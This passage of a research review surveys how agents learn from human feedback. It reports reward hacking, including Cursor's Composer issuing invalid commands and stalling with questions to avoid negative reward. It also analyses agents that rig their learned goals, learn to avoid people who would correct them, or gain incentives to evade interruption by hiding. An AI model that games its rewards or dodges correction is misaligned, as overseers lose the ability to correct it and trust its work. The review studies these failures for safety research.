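Logs contain real people's words, but the people were responding to an older model and never saw the effect of their feedback. Simulated users can respond to every new version of the agent, but they are unusually helpful. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users gave such feedback on 97.0 percent of tasks and real users on 50.4 percent. After the researchers adjusted for the kinds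 of task, the figures were 96.7 and 54.0 percent.

In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe other differences between simulated and real people, such as a lack of individual variation. They tried to make a simulator more realistic by training it with feedback in words. A judge model criticised each attempt, the simulator tried again with the criticism in its prompt, and training used both attempts. The simulator's average score on ten tests of human-like behaviour rose from 0.53 to 0.73, compared with 0.68 when it was trained with scores alone. Better simulators could make experiments such as OpenClaw-RL's more informative, although here too a model provided the feedback.

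Users' politeness can mislead a learner. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small language models worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In some versions of the experiment, a separate model picked out these attempts from the user's request and reaction, without seeing the result. An early version of that model classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise.

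When a later version faced simulated shoppers who were polite about failures, three of its five agents collapsed after the first night's training on those failures. Kongsilp then changed the model so that it first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this change, for two weeks four of five agents stayed close to those trained on the true outcomes.

An agent that reads a user's reaction correctly can still be misled if the user doesn't know what happened. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to change. They often thanked the agent for work it hadn't done, and 80 percent of the attempts it trained on were failures. Across 97 two-week runs of the shopping task, agents tended to end up worse when failures made up a larger share of their training examples (rank correlation of −0.81).

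### Products that learn from their users

Companies have also trained models on feedback from people using their products. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a tool for writing software with AI, turned users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards. The company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each round of training used billions of tokens from real interactions, and the company tested the new version for serious declines before releasing it.

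This is much faster than collecting logs for the next major release, so the feedback is nearly always about the current model. Users still don't see the agent change during a conversation, though someone who works all day might use several versions of it.

Cursor compared the old and new versions by giving them to different users. With the new version, the agent's edits remained in the users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 percent less often. Replies also came 10.3 percent faster. These changes are small, but they come from people doing their own work. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of words, because the rewards also depended on the edits the agent made, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how much the users' messages contributed.

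Cursor also found that Composer exploited gaps in the reward calculation. At first, the system discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

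Users can also correct an agent without writing to it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model on what developers at Tencent Cloud did after it made a suggestion. The system waited until a developer had finished with that part of the file, then used the code left there as the correct answer. A language model shortened this code to a suitable length for a suggestion. Developers accepted 25.7 percent of the model's suggestions before this training and 35.7 percent afterwards.

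This is a larger improvement than Cursor reported, but the two companies measured different things. A finished edit also gives the model the exact answer it should have produced, which it would have to infer from a complaint. Edits are available only when the user is able and willing to make them. Someone who asks an agent for a program because they can't write one can correct the agent only in words.

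## Does the agent learn faster, and does the gain last without the person?

Many experiments report that feedback made an agent learn faster, but they measure speed in different ways. Researchers may count the agent's steps, its episodes, the trainer's remarks or the time the trainer spends. Steps matter most when every movement wears out a robot, and the trainer's time does when it is limited. None of these measures shows whether the agent will still do well without the person.

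### What "faster" can mean

Suppose two people train identical robots until each does its task reliably. Both robots take one step per second. One trainer presses buttons while the robot keeps moving. The other speaks, and the robot stops for five seconds to interpret each remark.

| | Buttons | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 30 | 12 |
| Steps | 30 × 10 = 300 | 12 × 15 = 180 |
| Presses or remarks | 150 | 60 |
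| Trainer's time | 300 s = 5 minutes | 180 s + 60 × 5 s = 8 minutes |

Speech wins on the first three measures, but the person with the buttons finishes three minutes earlier.

Counting remarks can also mislead because a badly taught agent takes more steps, which gives the trainer more chances to comment. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example from Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build enough speed to climb out. One simulated trainer judged every step correctly and gave 58,355 evaluations in an average run. Another commented on only 27 percent of steps and was wrong about half the time, but it gave 486,503 evaluations, more than eight times as many, because its agent learned so poorly.

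An agent that stored each evaluation and reused it needed only 668 evaluations from the perfect trainer, but it took about 73,000 steps in total, roughly a quarter more than the agent that received a fresh evaluation every time. The same study also compared recommendations for single situations with general rules, such as accelerating right whenever the car is already moving right. The agent learned about equally well from 254 recommendations or two rules. The study didn't measure how long people need to think of a rule, so it is unknown whether rules save time. They would take the trainer more time if writing one took more than 127 times as long as giving a recommendation.

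### Judging the last move or suggesting the next

The simulated trainers' error rates came from an earlier trial with people. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) recruited 20 university students with no experience of machine learning and explained the best strategy for Mountain Car to them. Each student then trained an agent for one episode. Ten gave evaluative feedback by pressing a key to agree or disagree with the agent's last action, which raised or lowered its reward by 1. The other ten gave guidance, called informative advice in the study, by pressing "left" or "right" to choose the next action. The students had half a second per step to respond, which they could adjust, and could stop whenever they thought the agent had learned enough or they got tired.

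The guidance was correct 94.9 percent of the time and the evaluations 48.5 percent. People giving guidance also responded on 47.3 percent of steps, compared with 26.9 percent for people giving evaluations, and they advised on more than twice as many steps before stopping.

The difference in accuracy is far too large to be chance, but the evidence that people are more willing to give guidance is weaker. The difference in response rate had a p-value of 0.11, which the researchers counted as significant because they had set their threshold at 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05, citing the small number of participants. That threshold is exactly the p-value of another of their comparisons, which concerned how well people thought the agent followed their advice. Both groups were about equally content with the time they had spent.

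Even people who knew the strategy answered a yes-or-no question wrongly about half the time. Bignold and colleagues suggest that people often answered late, so the agent applied their answers to the wrong action. Late guidance does less harm because the best action usually stays the same for many steps. The map of errors supports this explanation, since most of the incorrect guidance came in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes.

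The trial's results may therefore reflect timing more than people's judgement. Correcting for reaction time, as Suhr and Artzi did in CerealBar, might have made many of the evaluations correct.

The trial was small, with students giving advice on only about nine steps on average, and it wasn't designed to measure how well the agents learned. In the later simulations, the agent learned faster with guidance as frequent and accurate as the students' than it did alone. With evaluations like theirs, it found the best solution only if it stored the evaluations and gradually stopped relying on them. But the simulated trainers made mistakes at random, whereas people's mistakes probably cluster where the agent changes what it is doing.

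### More information and more variety

A sentence can combine an evaluation with guidance, and people can phrase the same advice in many ways. In *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Xi, He and colleagues (2024) tested both combined feedback and varied phrasing in four simulated environments, including household tasks, a message-delivery game and a robot arm. The agents learned without anyone watching, from 100 to 20,000 stored attempts per environment made by a player that sometimes acted at random.

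At each step of these attempts, a program compared the player's move with an expert's and added a comment. The comment could be about the last move ("You are doing well so far"), the next move ("Turn back") or both. Some agents trained on fixed sentences, while others trained on GPT-4's rewordings, with 70 to 200 versions of each sentence. The agent was a neural network that learned to predict the player's next action from these comments, its observations and its rewards.

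| Comments during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.95% |
| Fixed sentences about the last and next moves | 47.81% |
| Reworded sentences about the last and next moves | 57.95% |

GPT-4 also commented in its own words during the test, which put agents trained on fixed sentences at a disadvantage. Xi and colleagues therefore tested one of these agents in a household environment using the fixed sentences from its training. Its score rose from 0.285 to 0.325, still well below the 0.442 of the agent trained on varied wording. Training on varied wording thus seems to have helped beyond preparing the agent for GPT-4's style.

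The researchers also forced agents to make mistakes and measured how often their next action was correct. After a move in the wrong direction, an agent trained on comments about past moves recovered 46.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.6 percent for one trained without language. After a mistake in opening a bin, which had three possible methods, the figures were 24.8 and 23.5 percent. The gain was smaller, as expected, because being told an action was wrong helps less when more options remain.

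"Faster" can also mean needing fewer examples of a new task. Agents that had trained on both kinds of comment did about as well after five or ten examples as the others did after 20. In the message-delivery game, they scored 0.608 after 20 examples, compared with 0.270 for agents that had first trained without language. All the agents received comments while learning the new task, so the first group had the advantage of already knowing how to use comments.

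In these experiments, agents with comments received more information than agents without them, so a number given at the same moments might have helped as much. Earlier work had the same problem. In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) used BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". The agents trained on 1,280 stored attempts for each single-room level and 12,800 for each maze, all produced by random moves. A program commented when an action was impossible ("You can't pick up doors") or completed part of the task.

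Adding both kinds of comment to the instruction raised the average share of subgoals completed by 4.3 percentage points. Replacing the instruction with comments raised it by 5.0 points, even though this agent had neither comments nor an instruction during the test. That suggests the comparison agent had barely learned to use its instructions. In a second comparison, adding comments to an agent that received only a target score raised performance by 25.8 points on the easiest level but lowered it by 9.0 points on one of the hardest.

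A follow-up, *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025), compared sentences with numerical rewards more fairly by having a program generate both from the same rules and with similar frequency. The agents learned by imitation from about 12,000 attempts per task, roughly 8,000 of which contained mistakes. The sentences let them tell good moves from bad ones instead of copying everything. These agents handled new combinations of objects and instructions significantly better than agents trained only on perfect attempts.

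Agents given numbers did about as well as agents given sentences. Giving agents both didn't significantly improve success, but it did make them more robust to disturbances. In this setting, most of the benefit seems to have come from frequent information about which moves were good, rather than from the use of words. But an agent with few possible actions may have little use for an explanation, and the sentences came from templates, so they couldn't contain advice the programmers hadn't thought of.

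### When the comments stop

In Xi and colleagues' main results, the agents received comments during the test, some of which told them what to do next. The agents did better when the comments came more often. When the researchers removed all comments from the test, agents trained on varied language beat those trained without language in some environments and only roughly matched them in others. Much of the 20-point gain therefore depended on continued help.

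In the 2023 BabyAI experiment, by contrast, agents usually did better without comments during the test. Those trained on instructions and both kinds of comment scored 7.2 points lower when the comments continued. McCallum and colleagues suspect that the mix of comments changed between training and the test. The training attempts were random moves, so the agents may have learned to expect many complaints about walls and doors that a better player would not receive. The comments also described only what had just happened, so they couldn't guide an agent as GPT-4's suggestions did.

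The difference between the two experiments shows why researchers should report scores both with and without comments, especially when the agent takes the comments as input. Comments that affect only the agent's rewards can't steer it directly during a test.

A gain can also wear off as the person continues to teach. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports a test of FLEX, which adds and removes the features a robot uses, that measured performance after each successive stage of corrections. FLEX kept its high performance, but the comparison systems got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features, a decline that a single test right after the first correction would have missed.

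### A learned stand-in for the trainer

An agent may still have a lot to learn when its trainer gets tired. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues tried to continue the training by building a model of each trainer. They recruited 50 adults with no prior knowledge of the tasks or the algorithms. The participants rated the agent continuously with a mouse instead of words, moving it over a window whose positions ranged from very bad to very good.

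The system shifted the ratings by one or two seconds, depending on the game, to allow for reaction time, and added them to the game's reward:

*r*ₜ = *r*ₜ(person) + *r*ₜ(game)

Meanwhile, a second network learned to predict the person's rating *f* from the state and action by minimising the squared error. After ten minutes the person stopped giving ratings, and the predicted rating *f̂* replaced *f* for another ten minutes of training. Unlike TAMER, GUIDE uses the prediction as a reward, so the agent can combine it with the game's own reward and plan ahead.

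In two maze games, where the goal was to find treasure or catch an opponent, an agent trained with a person's ratings had a success rate up to 30 percent higher than one trained by the same algorithm without ratings. It also reached the level of the agent trained without ratings in half the training time. In a simpler bowling game, there was little difference. The researchers tested the agents on new mazes, and the ratings affected only the reward, so these scores measure what the agents could do alone.

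The results also depended on the trainer. Before the sessions, participants took six short tests of skills such as reaction time and mentally rotating shapes, and those with higher scores tended to train better agents. (The paper gives the correlation as 7.522, which must be a misprint, because correlations can't exceed 1.)

GUIDE provides strong evidence that ten minutes of feedback from ordinary people can speed up learning, but weaker evidence that the stand-in helps after the person leaves. The researchers checked the stand-in's predictions on a few new attempts, and didn't compare guided agents that continued with it to guided agents that continued with the game's reward alone. The guided agents may have kept their lead because of what people had already taught them. Their advantage in exploring the maze, for example, was clearest in the first ten minutes and later disappeared.

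The stand-in also assumes that a person would always rate the same behaviour the same way. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, found that in the ratings from the same 50 people, similar behaviour often received very different scores, especially in the maze games. They suggest that people at first reward an agent for trying and later expect results. The virtual-dog experiment behind COACH found a similar pattern.

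If a trainer rates a detour at +0.6 in the second minute and −0.2 in the ninth, a network that minimises squared error will predict about +0.2, which matches neither rating. Ji and Chen instead compare ratings only within five-second windows, in which the person's standards should be fairly stable. Each window contains ten ratings and therefore 45 pairs. The system treats the higher-rated behaviour in each pair as preferred and ignores pairs whose ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the scale. A reward model trained on these preferences then replaces the person.

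This worked better than GUIDE's stand-in when the person's feedback was good. A version that let the models of all the trainers vote did well even when some trainers were unreliable, and it outperformed a detailed reward that experts had programmed, which the GUIDE researchers had treated as an upper limit. The comparison started from agents saved when the people stopped, so it tests the stand-ins directly. A vote among models of 50 people suits tasks with a shared goal, such as finding treasure, but it would be a poor substitute for someone who wants the robot to do things their own way.

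### A language model as the trainer

A language model can also replace the person from the beginning. Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models*, describe Lafite-RL, in which a user writes one prompt explaining the scene and another explaining how to judge the robot, and a language model then gives the feedback. Every four steps, the model receives a description of the latest movement, including the coordinates of the gripper and the objects, and can call a function that measures distances. It identifies which phase of the task the robot is in and writes an evaluation. A program searches the evaluation for "good move" or "bad move" and adds 1 or −1 to the reward, or nothing if it finds neither.

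The researchers trained a simulated robot arm on two tasks, three times each, and then tested it for 100 episodes without the language model.

| Task | With comments during training | Without comments |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing buttons | 70.3% | 41.6% |
| Taking an umbrella out of a stand | 68.7% | 26.1% |

The gain lasted without the trainer, which in this case was a small open model, weak by 2026 standards. The comments didn't have to be perfect, because the robot also received a reward of 100 for completing the task, which could outweigh many mistaken judgements.

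These results don't show that a person could have had the same effect. Each training run lasted 200,000 steps, so the model would have made about 50,000 judgements. At five seconds each, a person would need about 69 hours to make that many. By comparison, GUIDE's participants gave roughly 1,200 ratings in ten minutes. A person could also get bored, and wouldn't have the exact coordinates that the model was given. Chu and colleagues measured learning in training steps, while acknowledging that the frequent exchanges with the model take a lot of time.

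The experiment also gives no evidence that words help, because the robot learned only from a plus or minus sign, not from the sentences the model wrote. Without comments, the robot received a reward only at the end of the task, so a programmed bonus for moving closer to the button might have helped as much. Lafite-RL does offer a way to get frequent rewards from a written description of the task, without a person to watch the robot or a programmer to write a reward formula.

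### The main experiments side by side

The table covers the main experiments on robots, games and language-model agents. The last column shows whether researchers tested the agent without new feedback.

| Experiment | Source of feedback | Compared with | Result | Tested alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CerealBar (Suhr and Artzi) | Live users, buttons | The first version of the agent | 83.6% v 70.4% of instructions correct | Yes, no learning during games |
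| ECLAIR | About a dozen people, speech | Two buttons | Success rate over 70% higher | No |
| Newtonian Action Advice | 24 people, speech | Spoken praise and criticism | Less training time, more reward | Unclear |
| A3PS | A network trained on written advice | No advice | Reached the goal, while the other agent stayed put | Yes |
| *From Words To Rewards* | 26 people, typing | Choices between paths | 25.5% v 0% perfect paths, with instructions on phrasing | Yes, between comments |
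| QuickLAP (Abi Nader and colleagues) | 15 people, speech and steering | Speech or steering alone | More accurate estimate of the goal | Yes |
| Yell At Your Robot | Live trainers, speech | The robot before corrections | 15–45 points more success | Yes |
| OLAF | One student, typing | Automatic edits without comments | 63.8% v 55.4% success | Yes |
| Language model predictive control | 35 people, typing | The original model | 34.8% v 17.5% success on first attempts | Yes |
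| OpenClaw-RL | Simulated users, text | Scores without hints | 10.3 v 14.1 sessions | Yes, first replies |
| Bignold and colleagues | 20 people, keys | Evaluation instead of guidance | 94.9% v 48.5% of advice correct | No |
| Xi and colleagues | Programs and GPT-4, text | No language | 57.95% v 37.95% average score | Yes, but much of the gain disappeared |
| BabyAI, 2023 (McCallum and colleagues) | A program, text | Instructions alone | 4.3 points more subgoals | Yes |
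| FOSSIL (McCallum and colleagues) | A program, text | Equally frequent numbers | About the same success | Yes, among other tests |
| GUIDE (Zhang and colleagues) | 50 people, mouse | No person | Success rate up to 30% higher | Yes |
| Lafite-RL (Chu and colleagues) | A language model, good or bad | No comments | 70.3% v 41.6% and 68.7% v 26.1% success | Yes |

The sizes of the gains aren't comparable, because the tasks, measures and baselines differ. An agent that beats its own earlier version may have benefited from the extra training, whatever the trainer said. One that beats an agent without feedback may have benefited from frequent judgements, which the trainer could have given by pressing a button instead of using words.

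Several experiments in the table had live people give feedback in words and also tested the agent on its own. None of them compared words with a wordless way for people to give the same information. FOSSIL came closest, using a program in place of people, and found little difference in success.

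## How can feedback during training teach the wrong thing?

Feedback can speed up learning and still leave an agent with the wrong behaviour, even when the trainer knows the task and pays attention. Suppose the table robot is two steps from its target. The trainer says "good" after each step towards the target and nothing after a step away from it. To the trainer, "good" means the step was correct. If the robot treats each "good" as a reward of 1 and tries to collect as much reward as possible, it may never reach the target.

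### Praise that the agent can collect forever

With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the target earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the episode ends there. If the robot instead steps forward, steps back and starts again, forever, it earns

1 + 0 + 0.9² + 0 + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

Stepping back carries no penalty and lets the robot earn the same praise again. Repeating this loop earns more discounted reward than finishing whenever the discount factor is above about 0.62. A time limit doesn't solve the problem, since the robot can go back and forth until it has just enough time left to finish.

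The trainer could break the loop by criticising each step back, as long as the criticism counted for more than about 0.71. Praise for finishing would also work if it were worth more than about 4.7 ordinary remarks. Trainers usually don't seem to do either.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to teach a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, each participant saw 24 different dogs make one move each. They responded with a slider that ran from an electric shock through scolding, no response and praise to a few treats. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that a dog could exploit by walking in circles. The researchers had asked the participants which combinations of feedback a dog would find worthwhile, so they did not have to assume how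 many treats make up for a shock.

Fifteen of the participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any part of the path, even in the wrong direction, so it could have earned treats by pacing back and forth. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new people. Half had a slider with only physical responses, such as a tap or a rub, and half had one with only praise and scolding. Loops that the dog could exploit for repeated rewards were about equally common in both groups (36 and 35 out of 40).

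People gave less praise as a dog improved, as the trainers did in the experiment behind COACH, but they reduced it slowly. After two days of perfect behaviour, a six-step detour through the garden still earned the dog a positive total on average. After seven days, the total was no longer significantly above zero, though people still rewarded the individual steps along the path.

In the last three experiments, 540 people trained simulated dogs or children that actually learned from the feedback. Some learners treated the feedback as a sign of which action was correct, and people easily taught them the whole task. Others tried to maximise their total reward, and these learned to stay on the path but often kept collecting praise there instead of going into the house. A simulated trainer that gave a large reward at the house and punished wrong turns could teach every type of learner, but people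 whose dogs kept collecting praise this way didn't reduce it.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments mainly to communicate. Later experiments on punishment support this conclusion. According to *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

### Three ways to break the loop

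The simplest remedy is to make the agent consider only the immediate feedback, as TAMER does. A step forward then earns 1 and a step back earns 0, so the robot goes forward. This works if the trainer judges each action by where it leads, but not if the trainer praises every step on the path, because going forward and going back then look equally good. An agent that ignores the future also can't use a reward that arrives only at the end of the task.

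Systems that add a trainer's judgements to a task reward, such as GUIDE and Lafite-RL, have to take future rewards into account. This exposes them to loops, in which the agent keeps collecting single points instead of finishing the task. Lafite-RL's large reward for finishing gives the agent much less incentive to do this.

Ng, Harada and Russell, whom Ho and colleagues cite for the idea of these loops, worked out in 1999 how to add rewards without creating them. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from *s* to the next state *s*′ is

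F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps to the target, so it is −2 at the start, −1 one step away and 0 at the target.

| Move | Calculation | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| From two steps away to one | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 | +1.1 |
| From one step away to the target | 0.9 × 0 + 1 | +1.0 |
| From one step away back to two | 0.9 × (−2) + 1 | −0.8 |

Finishing now earns 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 2. Each round of the loop earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, and repeating it forever earns 0.38/(1 − 0.81), which is also 2. Going back and forth therefore earns the robot no more than finishing, so any reward for completing the task makes finishing the better choice.

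This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. Over a whole episode the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total bonus depends only on where the robot started, if the potential is zero wherever an episode can end. The bonuses therefore can't change which behaviour is best, though they can help the robot find good behaviour sooner.

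Few trainers would give feedback in this form, since they would have to take back a precise amount of reward for every step in the wrong direction. A program could do the arithmetic if the trainer only said how promising each situation looked. But the guarantee also limits what the trainer can teach. In the radiation game that Krening and Feigh used, the reward formula slightly favoured the dangerous route. A trainer whose advice acted only through a potential could help the agent find that route faster but could not teach it to prefer the safe one.

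The remaining option is to treat praise as evidence of what the trainer wants, as the successful learners in Ho and colleagues' experiments did. This fits how people teach, but it also makes the agent depend on how accurate the evidence is.

### Trainers who are wrong

Wrong feedback can be worse than none, as Griffith and colleagues found with nearly random labels. Their method, Advise, handled such labels only because they supplied the labels' accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that a later study confirmed the approach with human trainers.

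Advise uses the accuracy *C* to set how much a label counts. Suppose an action has received three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones.

| Assumed accuracy *C* | Probability that the action is best |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 |

The last row describes a trainer who is wrong four times out of five. If the agent knows this, it can reverse the trainer's labels, which makes them as useful as labels from a trainer who is right four times out of five.

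To estimate *C*, the agent needs another source of information. If it already knows the best action in 20 situations, for example from experience with the task's own reward, and the trainer labelled 14 of them correctly, then *C* is about 0.7. The agent could also compare trainers with one another. Ji and Chen's voting method does something similar by taking a vote among the models of 50 people, so that the unreliable ones are outvoted. Neither approach works when a single trainer's remarks are the agent's only guide to the goal.

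Using a single number for a trainer's accuracy also means assuming that mistakes are spread evenly. Suppose that a trainer is right 80 percent of the time overall but always wrong about one corner. After five labels there, Advise would give the wrong action a 99.9 percent probability of being right. More feedback normally corrects random mistakes, but here it makes the agent more confident in the error. Real mistakes probably cluster, as suggested by Bignold and colleagues' map of wrong advice in the middle of the valley.

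Trainers also differ in what they mean by the same feedback. Zhang and colleagues point out that the kind of feedback trainers give can vary with the task, the trainer and even the instructions the trainer has received. They suggest that an agent could estimate which kind it is getting and adapt during training. For example, an agent that has learned from people who stay silent when they disapprove could adjust to a trainer who stays silent when satisfied.

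A hostile trainer is harder to handle, because someone who wants to mislead an agent about one thing can be honest about everything else. An agent that estimated its trainers' accuracy would rate that person as highly accurate. Language models that learn from their users face this problem, since anyone can send them messages. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their self-distillation method does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial feedback. Users could reward evasive or rule-breaking answers and shift the model a little each time.

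The method tends to ignore irrelevant messages, but it can still learn from a relevant, harmful one. If a user writes "stop warning me about the dosage", the model can easily infer what its answer would have looked like without the warning, and training then makes the warning less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the text given to the hindsight model could include principles for interpreting feedback. The model might then identify some requests it shouldn't learn from.

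### An agent that can choose what it hears

An agent that learns its goal from feedback can also influence that feedback. Suppose a person is teaching a kitchen robot to make omelettes but will settle for toast, which is easier, if the omelettes keep burning. If the robot plans to score as well as possible on whatever goal it ends up with, it has a reason to burn the omelettes so that the person settles for toast.

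Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse this problem mathematically. Their example is a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and accepts the answer as the goal. The child earns 10 for success as a banker and only 1 for success as a doctor, because banking is the easier goal. What matters is how the parents would answer:

- **The parents agree.** The child doesn't know whether they favour banking or medicine, but both would give the same answer. Asking either parent reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call this way of learning *uninfluenceable*.
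- **The parents answer independently.** Each is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, so the process is *unriggable*. But when the parents would disagree, the choice of parent still settles the goal.
- **The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor".** The child can now pick a goal by picking a parent. This process is *riggable*.

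In an uninfluenceable process, the agent's actions can only provide evidence about which goal is correct. Formally, the probability of a reward function *R* after a history *h* has to take the form

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*)

where the sum runs over every way the world might be, μ. What the agent sees and does can change its estimate of μ, but the link between μ and the correct goal stays fixed. The weaker condition, that a process is unriggable, requires only that the agent can't change the goal it will end up with *on average*.

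An agent can manipulate its goal even when it can't change the odds of each possible goal. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides its colour, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can press a switch that reverses the goal but not the colour. Either way, the goal is equally likely to be a win for White or a win for Black, so the process is unriggable. The agent still presses the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

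An agent with a riggable learning process can even choose an action that is worse under every possible goal. Suppose that asking the mother costs the child one point whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because her answer makes banking the right career, and the child then earns 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of this kind, while any riggable process will lead to one if its goals are relabelled in a suitable way.

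They also trained agents by Q-learning in a small grid, with the money on one side of the starting point and a stethoscope on the other. The father stood one square away and the mother two, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The researchers compared an ordinary agent with a *counterfactual* one, whose goal was always what the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. They treated this goal as the correct one when measuring the true rewards.

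| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent did | Reward it counted | True reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoided both parents and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asked the father, who was closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Unknown, but the same | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

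The second row is the most worrying for anyone who trains an agent by talking to it. As long as the agent didn't ask, it could count the money as half right, so it learned to keep away from anyone who would correct it. It learned to avoid its parents through ordinary trial and error, without anyone programming it to do so.

The counterfactual agent avoids these problems because nothing it does can change what its mother *would* have said. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with a goal in a sealed envelope. An agent that must follow whatever someone writes in the envelope an hour from now can write its own instructions, but it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if it must instead follow what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on.

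This solution fits badly with feedback during training, because trainers watch an agent in order to comment on what it actually does. A trainer would not have said "you should have gone right" if the robot had never moved. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. They write that a learning process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable", and that an uninfluenceable one requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to change.

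Their argument also applies only to agents that benefit from future feedback. ECLAIR's robot considers only the immediate remark, so it gains nothing by steering what the trainer says next. It can still learn to do whatever gets a "good" now, which is a problem when the trainer is easy to fool.

### What an agent learns from being stopped

Trainers sometimes stop the agent as well as comment on what it does, and stopping it can also teach it something they didn't intend. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It often rains, and on half of the trips outside someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. Fetching boxes then yields an average reward of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person wanted to keep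 it dry and still thinks fetching boxes is the more important job.

If the rain were part of the task, staying indoors would be sensible. Orseau and Armstrong instead want the robot to treat the interruptions as external and behave as if they will never happen again. They therefore build the interruption into the agent. When someone presses the button, another policy briefly chooses the robot's actions, for instance by making it stop. Whether this distorts learning depends on the update rule.

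*Q-learning*, one of the most common reinforcement learning algorithms, moves an action value towards

*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

where the maximum is over all possible next actions *a*′. *Sarsa*, another standard algorithm, moves it towards

*r* + γQ(*s*′, *a*_next)

where *a*_next is the action that the agent really takes next. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the robot has just gone outside, which earns nothing in itself. Carrying in a box would be worth 1, and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning uses the best next action and values going outside at 0.9, whether or not someone then stops the robot. Sarsa uses 0.9 when the robot carries on and 0 when someone stops it. With interruptions on half of the trips, its estimate averages 0.45, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting boxes.

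Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under certain conditions, interruptions don't bias what Q-learning eventually learns but can bias what Sarsa learns. A small change fixes Sarsa by making its update use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it.

The proof assumes that the robot keeps trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if someone always stops it at the same place. The robot therefore has to ignore some button presses, though fewer and fewer over time. Under one schedule that the proof allows, it ignores a press with probability 1/log *t* at step *t*. After a million steps, it would still ignore about one press in 14. Different constants would lower this rate, but a stop button that sometimes does nothing is hard to accept on a machine that can hurt someone. The result also depends on how the person intervenes. If they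 pick the robot up and carry it inside, the move is part of the robot's surroundings, and even Q-learning will learn that going outside often fails.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends these results to any system that changes an agent's chosen action, including filters that block dangerous moves. It shows that Sarsa's vulnerability depends on whether the update uses the action the agent chose or the one the supervisor substituted. Researchers had suspected that Sarsa was vulnerable because it learns the value of the policy it is following, while Q-learning can learn about a better one. But a version of Sarsa that still learns about its own policy can ignore interventions just as Q-learning does.

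| What the algorithm optimises | Incentive to avoid intervention |
|---|---|
| Value of the best next action (Q-learning) | None |
| Value of the next action its own policy would choose (modified Sarsa) | None |
| Value of the action that really follows (Sarsa) | To reach situations where intervention costs it less, for example by hiding |
| Total reward of the whole policy (evolution strategies) | The same, and also to make the policy itself harder to catch |

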